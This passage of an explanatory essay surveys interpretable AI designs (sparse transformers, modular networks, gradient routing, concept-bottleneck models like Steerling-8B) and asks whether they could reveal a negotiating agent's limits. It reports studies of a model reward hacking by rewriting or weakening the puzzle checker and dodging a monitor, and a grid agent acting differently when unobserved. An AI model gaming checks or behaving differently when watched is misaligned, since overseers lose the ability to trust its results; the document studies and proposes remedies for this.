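An independent replication in 2026 used models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two language tasks, though the advantage was weaker and less consistent on a third. The replication also found that the circuits often disagreed with the full models they came from.

One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and about 10 nodes were enough to do this well. The replication then replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. There was no reason for the full model to have learned this task. Pruning had built a mechanism for it by switching off selected parts of the model and leaving others that normally did something else.

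Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned circuit. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the pronoun circuit, an attention component focused on the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence after pruning.

The third problem was that pruned circuits could fail on new inputs. The task used sentences such as "When Peter arrived, Kim greeted", where the right continuation is "him", and the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been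 relying only on the second rule. Yet of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced a circuit that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

This matters more in bargaining than in research, because an agent's owner may choose which circuit to disclose. The owner could run the search 100 times and publish the most reassuring circuit. That circuit would be small and readable and would perform the chosen task, but it could still misrepresent how the agent treats an unusual offer.

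The replication's author blamed the pruning method and said the results had little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. The numbers also don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. The replication replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average because that usually gave smaller circuits. Its author later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, but this would also have given circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

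Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of a stricter test, causal scrubbing. In this test, the result must stay the same when a tester replaces any supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on another input, or swaps any two activations that the explanation treats as equivalent.

### Deleting parts adversarially

Part of the problem is that pruning deletes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose two nodes outside it contribute +3 and −3 to the score for some answer. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, but deleting either one alone moves the score by 3. In a large network, a search can find many important nodes whose contributions cancel and remove them together.

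A remedy is to delete the supposedly irrelevant parts in many different combinations. These can be chosen at random or by an adversary, which is a second search for the most damaging combination. If the circuit is sufficient, none of these deletions should matter much. The adversary needs some restrictions, since it could otherwise break an accurate circuit by exploiting random noise. One safeguard is to make it use the same set of deletions for a whole batch of inputs.

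Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built adversarial deletion into a method for ordinary dense networks. The method splits a model's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights. It looks for a split in which the model needs only a few components for any given input, and the others can be deleted, wholly or partly, in any combination. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then used what they learned to hand-edit the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

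That is a post-hoc method, and its success doesn't resolve the doubts about circuits from sparse models. Resolving them would require pruning sparse and dense models under a stricter test of this kind and checking whether the sparse circuits are still smaller. The replication's author proposed the same comparison.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single nonzero weights without pruning the model for a task. To find the inputs on which each weight matters, they set it to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model propose short descriptions of those places, written as Python functions. A typical description is "the current token is *import* or *from*".

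They scored each description by restoring the weight in only part of the text. Suppose the model's loss is 2.00 with the weight and 2.10 without it. If restoring the weight only where the description applies brings the loss down to 2.02, the description recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the description doesn't apply brings the loss down to 2.09, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80, so this description meets the passing score of 0.75. A description that applies to more than half of the text fails regardless of its score, because one that fits nearly everything would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

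The strictest version of the test required a weight's description to hold up reliably across ten further samples of text:

| Model | Pass rate on the original text | Pass rate under the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the replication | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from the replication | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

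About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models. The paper's summary gives a higher range, 12 to 31%, for the share of weights with a usable description. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

These results support sparse training without relying on the pruning method criticized in the replication, but they leave most of the nonzero weights unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that knowing when a weight matters does not show what it computes. Their descriptions seldom cover more than two or three neighbouring tokens. A weight that helped to compare an offer with a limit stated 50 lines earlier would probably fail the test, even if its function were simple.

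### Larger sparse models

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models of about 416 million parameters with 25% to 90% of their weights at zero. They compared circuits in detail at 75%, which leaves about 100 million nonzero weights. That is more than the tens of millions at which OpenAI's researchers ran into difficulty, but the models are also much less sparse, with one weight in four nonzero instead of one in 1,000. The task was also narrow, since the models only had to choose the next step in short, computer-generated logic proofs. The study therefore does little to show that readable sparse models can be made larger.

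Sheng and Fu's main finding is that comparisons between circuits can depend on how ties are broken. They listed the most important attention components in circuits from a dense model and a sparse one. The lists overlapped heavily when a fixed rule settled ties between equally important components, and much less when ties were settled at random. A counterpart checking whether an agent still worked the same way after an update could get either answer from the same two networks.

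Sparse activations may be easier to scale than sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models that differed in how many neurons each layer had and how many could be active at once. They estimated that a layer could go from 64 active neurons to eight with no loss of predictive ability if it had about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. This is encouraging, but the models had only five layers and wrote children's stories.

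According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), weight-sparse models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The survey also reported that a circuit, in any kind of model, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for. In a negotiation, the unexplained 20–40% could include the offers closest to the agent's limit.

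### Looking for a goal

leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) announced OpenAI's work. In a comment on the post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as the circuitry for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions". That circuitry presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

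None of the circuits described above is of that kind. The closest to a readable desire is in the story model of Korznikov and colleagues. Given a sentence about a hungry boy who goes looking for something to do, the model predicts the word "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven neurons reproduce most of that prediction, and one of them tracks whether a character is hungry. When the researchers set that neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

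But the hunger is Jack's, so it isn't evidence of what the model would pursue. The same problem would arise with bargaining agents. An agent that negotiates well probably has to represent the other side's limit as well as its own, so a counterpart who found a variable that behaved like a minimum price would need to work out whose minimum it was.

A limit looks like an easier target than a goal. Gao and colleagues partly explained how one of their models keeps track of a variable's type. One attention layer copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later layer uses the name to find that place again and retrieve the type. An agent with a limit of 88 in its prompt would need to look up the limit in a similar way, then compare it with the offer. Researchers could train a small sparse model to do this and try to interpret it.

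A goal is harder to isolate because pruning starts from a task with known right answers. A researcher can write down which quotation mark should close a string, but would already need a good idea of an agent's goal to write down what the agent would do across many situations. The nonsense task also shows that pruning can produce a circuit for behaviour the model never had, so finding a circuit would not prove that the agent has the goal.

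Gao and colleagues suggest a narrower use for their bridges. Developers could train a sparse counterpart to a leading model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking, rather than try to explain everything the model does. Their larger ambition, as leogao describes it, is a fully interpreted model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

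## Building with modular networks

The OpenAI researchers trained their sparse models first and then searched for the part that did a given job. In a modular network, each function is meant to sit in a separate module, so that a counterpart knows where to look. Switching modules off tests how well this separation has worked. A module is sufficient for its function if the function survives when every other module is off, and necessary if the function disappears when that module is off.

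### Why ordinary experts have no fixed subject

Many large language models already have modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains a set of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation because most experts go unused for each token. Training rewards the model for predicting text and usually adds a penalty for overusing some experts, but neither requires an expert to specialize in a subject. The model could predict text equally well whether its knowledge of prices was in one expert or spread across forty.

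*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) found no subject specialists among the experts in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters. The test used exam questions in 14 subjects and counted an expert as a specialist if the router was at least twice as likely to choose it for one subject as for any other.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) is more optimistic. It found that neurons inside experts mix far fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models, and argues that a reader can treat a whole expert as one interpretable unit. Across the twelve models studied, this mixing was lowest in those that used the fewest experts at once. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) had found the same tendency in toy models with artificial data.

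Both findings can be true, since an expert might handle a narrow grammatical pattern without covering a subject such as law. But a counterpart needs a particular function to be in a known place, and ordinary training does not produce that.

### Penalizing connections between modules

One way to separate modules is to penalize connections between them during training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) did this in small networks with little loss of accuracy. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark took inspiration from the brain and penalized long connections, so that neurons that work together end up close together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended that penalty to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

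Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler penalty. They divided each layer's neurons into equal groups at the start and measured the layer's clusterability:

C = (sum of squared weights inside the groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

If two weights of 3 lie inside groups and two weights of 1 cross between them, C is 18/20, or 0.9. At C = 1, no connection in that layer crosses between groups. Training minimizes the prediction loss minus λC, where λ sets how much separation matters. Ordinary training leaves C far below 1. When the researchers used a clustering algorithm to split an ordinary image classifier in two, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split.

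Researchers trained a classifier with four modules to recognize ten kinds of object. One module could identify deer by itself, and the network failed on deer without it. When the researchers pruned networks down to the connections needed for each kind of object, an ordinary network needed 61% more parameters on average than the modular one. They then fine-tuned ordinary and modular versions of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text. About 30% of the correct predictions they examined in the ordinary version depended on all four modules, compared with about 1% in the modular version.

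The researchers found no loss of performance on these tasks, but they also showed that a modular layer can represent fewer functions, which could matter on harder tasks. In GPT-2 they separated only the layers that process each token individually, so information could still pass between modules through attention.

The bigger drawback for a counterpart is that nobody chose what each module would learn. The module that recognized ships also helped recognize airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have pointed fronts. Similarly, a module that seems to enforce a seller's minimum price might actually handle every kind of refusal.

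Specialized modules can also depend on one another. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux (2026) had groups of neurons compete during training. Dense and sparse training both produced specialized modules, but only those from sparse training could work alone.

### Many small experts

If experts cover many subjects because there are too few of them, adding more should make each one more specialized. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that experts in image classifiers did become more specialized as their number rose. Park and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale in their language model, Monet, which has 262,144 experts in each layer.

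Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles its experts from parts. Each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half, giving 512 × 512 experts. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the scores. A training penalty discourages indecisive routing. This design saves memory, but the experts are not physically separate, since each shares its first half with 511 others.

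Many experts specialize in a recognizable subject. One responds to the names of US states and another to chemical formulas. The word fragment "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian". The researchers also trained a version on computer code and deleted the experts that its router used mainly for Python. The share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the average for five other languages fell by 1.1 points.

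Monet performs slightly worse than an ordinary model. The better of two 4.1-billion-parameter versions averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, while a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters and the same amount of training data averaged 52.0%. With five worked examples in each prompt, Monet scored 55.0% and the dense model 56.7%. Post-hoc tools can lower scores more. When the researchers passed part of another model's computation through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activity as a list of simpler features, that model's average fell from 57% to 47%.

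Removing a disposition toward toxic text was harder than removing knowledge of Python. Park and colleagues deleted the experts whose activity correlated most with toxic text. Deleting 4.1% of experts lowered the measured probability of toxic output on toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, with no loss on the benchmarks. Deleting 14.4% lowered it only to 56%, and benchmark scores began to fall. The researchers call their method of choosing experts basic, so a better one might remove more of the disposition. Still, dispositions are what a counterpart cares about, and the researchers did not find a small set of experts that contained this one.

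*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, MoE-X, which keeps most neurons inside each expert inactive and tends to route inputs to the experts with the fewest active neurons. MoE-X scored higher on interpretability than sparse autoencoders and predicted text better than GPT-2, though GPT-2 is much weaker than modern language models. After training either design, researchers still have to infer what each expert does from the inputs that activate it.

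### Sending the learning signal to a chosen part

Gradient routing lets the developer decide in advance what each module will learn. Each training example produces a gradient, the list of small weight adjustments that would improve the model's answer. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. If texts about virology can adjust only one module, most of what the model learns from them should end up there, and deleting the module should remove that knowledge.

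Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and found that it works even when many examples have no label. They explain this by an effect they call absorption. A module that has learned something useful from labelled virology texts also helps to predict unlabelled ones, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

In the early version, deleting the virology region from a model with 0.7 billion parameters raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on virology text. A short period of retraining repaired most of the damage to performance on ordinary text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the problem by also training the rest of the network with the removable part switched off. Isolating biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia slowed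 its learning of other subjects by 6%.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each restricted subject in every layer that processes tokens individually. Training on a text about a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared core. During training on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active alongside the core, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

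The researchers compared the modular model, after deleting a module, with models that had never seen the restricted texts. In a test on children's stories, they scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it first performed equally well, as a fraction of the full training run. On stories about deadlines, the modular model without its deadline module scored 0.61, and a model that had never read such stories scored 0.65. On general stories, the two models scored 0.94 and 0.96. Deleting the module was therefore about as effective as never teaching the subject, and it only slightly reduced performance on other stories. But even the model that had never read deadline stories predicted them fairly well, because it had learned from other stories.

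The pattern held in an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. As models grew, removing a module eliminated a larger share of the ordinary model's progress on the restricted subject. But Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. They measured only text prediction. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its production models.

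Those experiments isolated knowledge, while *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) isolated a tendency to cheat, which is closer to what a counterpart wants to find. Ward, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on number puzzles where it had to return a solution and the program that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, removing a rule from the check, or swapping in an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught only the first of these.

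When the model was penalized for cheating that the monitor caught, it learned to cheat another way, removing a rule in about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues instead added two modules, one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the module to be deleted, and all others updated both. Flagging did not change the reward, so the model gained nothing by hiding its cheating from the monitor. They also trained the model on separate coding problems using only the module they meant to keep.

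Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any of the three ways, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before this training. When the researchers let every attempt adjust both modules and then deleted the same one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so setting a module aside was not enough without control over what it learned.

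### A goal in its own module

The modular design that comes closest to having a readable goal is a model-based agent with three parts. A world model predicts the outcomes of each action, a reward or cost module scores them, and a planner searches for the actions with the best total score. The design separates the reward from the planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer cannot do from behaviour alone.

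Suppose a seller's reward module computes the money received minus 2 for each day of delay. A buyer who reads it learns that the seller would take 10 less to finish five days sooner, and that the seller gains nothing from the buyer's losses as such. The buyer would also need the other two parts to calculate the lowest payment the seller would accept. If the world model predicts with certainty that the seller could sell elsewhere for 100 in six days, walking away is worth 100 − 12 = 88, so the seller should accept any immediate payment above 88.

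That calculation is easy because the reward is a short formula, as in agents with explicit symbolic utilities. If the reward module is a neural network, perhaps one trained on human ratings, the counterpart still has to decipher a network, though a smaller one, to learn the goal.

Even with a readable formula, the agent may pursue something else. A planner can't search indefinitely, so many agents look a fixed number of steps ahead and estimate the rest. The score for a plan is then

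r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H + V(s_H),

where the r terms are the rewards predicted for the next H steps, and V is a value function, a learned estimate of all later reward from the situation s_H that the plan leads to. In a negotiation, the money arrives only when there is a deal. If the deal lies more than H steps away, the reward module contributes only the small costs of delay, and the value function decides almost everything.

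Suppose the buyer makes a final offer of 90. In training, buyers always raised their offers after a refusal, so the value function estimates that refusing is worth 95. The seller turns down 90, although accepting is the better choice according to both the stated reward and the world model's forecast. A value function can also learn to value the wrong thing. If friendly talks usually ended in good deals during training, it might assign a high value to friendliness, and the agent might make concessions just to keep the conversation pleasant.

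Other agents choose actions with a learned policy, a network that maps each situation directly to an action without a planner. The reward module shaped the policy during training but plays no part in its decisions, so reversing the module's sign after training would not change the agent's behavior. The module therefore fails the nativeness condition, however clearly it is written.

The cheating experiment shows how much policies trained on the same reward can differ. The routed and unrouted versions received the same reward for the same attempt, yet one cheated about 22% of the time and the other almost never. A counterpart who knew only the reward would have expected both to behave the same way.

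Cloud and colleagues trained agents to go to a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. The training program could only sometimes detect which one an agent reached, and the agent could tell when it was being observed. An agent trained on reward alone learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to a nearby ghost when unobserved. The researchers then used gradient routing to put diamond-seeking and ghost-seeking in separate modules. When they used only the diamond module, the agent headed for the diamond even when unobserved, which no reward available to the training program could have specified.

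### A negotiator with a removable limit

Gradient routing could be used to build a negotiator with a separate limit module, though none of these experiments involved bargaining. Suppose a language model sells goods for an owner who sets a minimum price of 88. During training, examples that depend on this limit, such as refusing a final offer of 85, update only the limit module. Examples of describing goods, doing arithmetic and haggling update the rest of the network, which also trains with the limit module switched off.

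With the module in place, the seller accepts a final offer of 89 and refuses 87. Deleting the module should remove that boundary. The seller might then accept everything or refuse everything, but its choice should no longer depend on which side of 88 the offer falls. A tester would repeat the experiment with the owner's limit set to 60 and to 120, because a surviving boundary can have more than one cause:

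| Seller's choices after deletion | Likely explanation | Consequence for a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| No boundary at any setting | Only the module held the limit | The displayed limit is probably the real one |
| The boundary still follows the owner's limit | Another part of the network also reads the owner's instructions | The seller could act on a limit that the module does not display |
| The boundary stays near 80 at every setting | The network learned a typical price from its training data | The seller may refuse 70 even when the module displays 60 |

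The fixed boundary seems the most likely failure. A model trained on thousands of sales conversations has probably learned roughly what a normal price is, even if nobody deliberately taught it, just as a model trained without any deadline stories could predict one fairly well.

Even if the boundary survives, the module may have been in use, because the second copy could be a backup that has no effect while the module is working. The tester could check this by leaving the module in place, changing only the number inside it and seeing whether the seller's choices change to match.

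If the boundary disappears, the deletion may have damaged the network generally, as it did in the early virology experiment. A seller that accepts 5 for a car may have lost the ability to compare numbers, so the tester should also check that it can still do arithmetic and describe its goods correctly.

Finally, the tester could retrain the seller on a few examples of refusing low offers. If the seller returned to its old limit of 88 when none of the examples revealed it, some record of that limit must have survived outside the module. A different limit would be much weaker evidence, since almost any capable model could learn a simple price limit from a few examples.

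## Language models with concept bottlenecks

The builders of a modular network can choose where a function goes, but they may still have to work out what the module computes. With a concept bottleneck, the developer first chooses some human-understandable quantities for the model to represent, then obtains training data labelled with them and trains the model to compute them as an intermediate step towards its answer.

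Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Suppose a model prices used bicycles from photographs. Its first part, φ, turns a photograph x into concepts c = φ(x), each 1 for yes or 0 for no. Its second part, ψ, turns the concepts into a price y = ψ(c) and receives no other information. In the simplest version, ψ is a weighted sum:

price = 200 − 40 × rust − 90 × bent frame − 20 × worn tyres

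If the model detects rust and a bent frame, it gives a price of 70. Training needs the right price and the right concepts for every photograph, because it reduces two losses together. The concept loss measures errors in φ's concepts, and the prediction loss measures errors in the price.

People can also correct the model by editing a concept. An inspector who sees that the frame is straight can change "bent frame" from 1 to 0, which raises the price to 160. A buyer can see from the formula that the model deducts 40 for rust and nothing for an ugly colour. Both can rely on the formula because the photograph affects the price only through the three concepts. For the same reason, a missing saddle, which none of the three concepts covers, does not change the price.

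### A channel for what the concepts miss

No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to choose its next word. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues adapted the design to generative models, which produce new data instead of a label or a price. They kept the named concepts c and added a second set of variables, u, that nobody labels:

x → (c, u) → y

The unnamed variables learn information that improves the output but is missing from the named ones. An extra penalty discourages them from duplicating the named concepts. Without it, u might also record that the frame is bent, and an inspector who corrected the named variable would leave the copy unchanged. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shin and colleagues (2023) showing that edits to concepts can fail to affect the output when a model has learned to send information along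 other paths.

### Building a library of 33,732 labels

Guide Labs used this design in Steerling-8B, whose weights it released in February 2026. A model trained on more than a trillion tokens needs far more labels than people can write. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company produced them:

1. It divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks. An existing language model tagged each chunk with phrases about its subject, purpose and style, which produced about 14 million different tags.
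2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged those that meant nearly the same thing.
3. It trained a smaller model to recognize the resulting concepts in any text, then used that model to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels, of which about 33,600 describe content. The rest come from fixed lists that Guide Labs added: about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and eight for categories relevant to AI alignment.

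Guide Labs tested a sample of the concept names on people. Participants first saw only the words most characteristic of a concept, and found a recognizable idea in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. They then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. The names therefore seem reasonable, but the labels on individual chunks are less reliable. An AI judge rated how well the smaller model's labels fitted text outside that model's training data, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

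### Splitting an output score exactly

Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over several steps. The concept module works with either kind of model. At each position, the last layer of the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, h. In an ordinary model, h goes straight to the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts:

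h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each weighted by that concept's activation. An activation is a number between 0 and 1, and a direction is a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual, ε, is what remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position.

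The output layer only multiplies and adds, so every token's score is a sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. Suppose a negotiating model gives the word "accept" a score of 4.0. Three named concepts contribute 2.1, 0.7 and −0.3, the unnamed concepts contribute nothing, and the residual contributes 1.5. The named concepts together contribute 2.5, or 62.5% of the net score. If a tester switches off the first concept and holds everything else fixed, the score falls by exactly 2.1.

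The tester has to hold the residual fixed because the model defines it as the remainder. If the model recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would grow by exactly what the tester had removed, and the score would return to 4.0. Because of this definition, in normal use the three parts always add up to h, the hidden state that the output layer would have received without the module, even if the concepts are meaningless.

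Training has to make the split informative, and Guide Labs adds three losses to the usual one for predicting text:

- The concept loss rewards activations that match the labels. A label shows that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk but not where, so the program calculates the probability that it appears at least once. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three positions give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
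- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones leave out, which shrinks the residual.
- The independence loss penalizes overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

The training program also blanks out some of the residual at random, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

### How much the named concepts explain

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, puts the concept module's share of each token's score at more than 84%. The later report gives 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. All of these figures count named and unnamed concepts together:

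share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

In the example above, the share is 2.5/4.0, or 62.5%. If the contribution of 2.1 came from an unnamed concept instead, the named concepts would contribute only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, or 10% of the score, but the share would still be (0.4 + 2.1)/4.0, or 62.5%. A share of 89.3% could therefore mean that the named concepts explain most of the output or very little of it.

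Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies what some of the unnamed concepts represent, including one for British spelling, one for the word "you" in six languages and one for typing errors. This is post-hoc interpretation, although the model does use these concepts to compute its output.

Even a high named share can mislead a counterpart, because a decision depends on the difference between two scores:

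| Word | Named concepts | Residual | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| refuse | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The named concepts supply most of both scores and add 0.5 more to the score for refusing than to the score for accepting. But the residual adds 0.7 more to the score for accepting, so the model accepts. A counterpart would need to see how much of the gap between the two scores comes from the named concepts and how much comes from the residual.

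Guide Labs originally planned to do without a residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design with only named and unnamed concepts. When the company later compared the two versions in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the one without a residual was clearly worse at predicting text and scored about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual.

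Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The model may need the residual mainly during training. If so, an owner could run the agent without the residual to reassure a counterpart, and accept slightly worse performance. The counterpart would still have to account for the 101,196 unnamed concepts.

### Whether the cost grows with size

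A small penalty for interpretability would matter much more if it grew with model size. To test whether it does, Guide Labs trained left-to-right and diffusion language models, each with and without the concept module. The models had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company concludes that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow.

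In each family of models, the loss fell roughly as a power of the computation used in training. The exponent was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it for the left-to-right models, and −0.053 and −0.072 for the diffusion models. The models with the module therefore improved faster, but this is probably an artefact of giving every model the same concept library. The library made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only about 5% in the largest, so it put the small models at a greater disadvantage. The results are still evidence against the module's penalty growing with scale, at least over the range tested.

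Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets for the models with concepts ranged only from 10^19 to about 3 × 10^20 operations, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these models. The best curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. Guide Labs compared the finished model with other developers' models but not with an otherwise identical model without the concept module, so the size of the penalty from adding the module at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

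The study also found that larger models detected the named concepts more accurately, separated them better from the unnamed ones and relied less on the residual. The words that each concept promoted also matched its name better in larger models. But instruction tuning undid some of this in Steerling-8B, raising the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts from 1.55 to 2.86. An agent that negotiates on someone's instructions would probably need instruction tuning.

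Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, of which about 84% were web text or question-and-answer versions of it, and then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. Guide Labs compared it with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the instruction-tuned versions:

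| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The base model scores about 11% below the average of its peers, and the instruction-tuned version about 26% below. Some of the gap must come from the smaller training budget, and some comes from a mistake unrelated to concepts. Late in the main training run, the program hid too much of the text the model was meant to learn from, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Later training recovered that loss, but these comparisons don't show how much of the remaining gap the concept module causes.

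### Outside tests

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. In June 2026, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that the company built on Steerling-8B. Outsiders can check some of the company's claims because the weights are public. But Guide Labs' first software release left out the training code, so outsiders could not use it to repeat the training.

Basu and colleagues tested whether editing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its mistakes in medical triage, the job of deciding which patients need urgent care. On 132 emergency cases written by a physician, the model flagged 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and set their activations to fixed values. Surprisingly, the best setting turned these concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 missed emergencies but made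 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Turning off 20 random concepts instead corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results are weaker evidence than they seem about whether editing concepts can fix a model's errors, because this model was close to guessing. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the emergencies and 31% of the harmless cases. Replacing its answers with random ones that flagged 36% of the emergencies, the same share as the 47 out of 132, would "correct" about 30 of the missed emergencies and "break" about 30 of the correct answers, much like turning off random concepts.

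The model may also have been unsuited to the task. Basu and colleagues describe its concept library as medical, but Guide Labs classifies only 8% of the concepts that way. They published in March 2026, before Guide Labs announced the instruction-tuned version, so they probably used the base model. They had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model that flagged 45% of the emergencies. Adding to its hidden states a direction found after training corrected 19 of 79 missed emergencies and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

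The position of the concept module may also limit what an edit can achieve. In the bicycle example, the concepts come before the decision, so correcting a concept corrects the price. In Steerling-8B, they come after the last layer of the transformer. Strengthening a concept for heart attacks makes words about heart attacks more likely, but it affects the earlier layers only through the words the model then writes. A negotiating model could settle on a refusal in its early layers and then activate a concept such as "declining an offer" while writing the refusal. A counterpart would see that the model was refusing, which the text already shows, but not the limit that led it to refuse.

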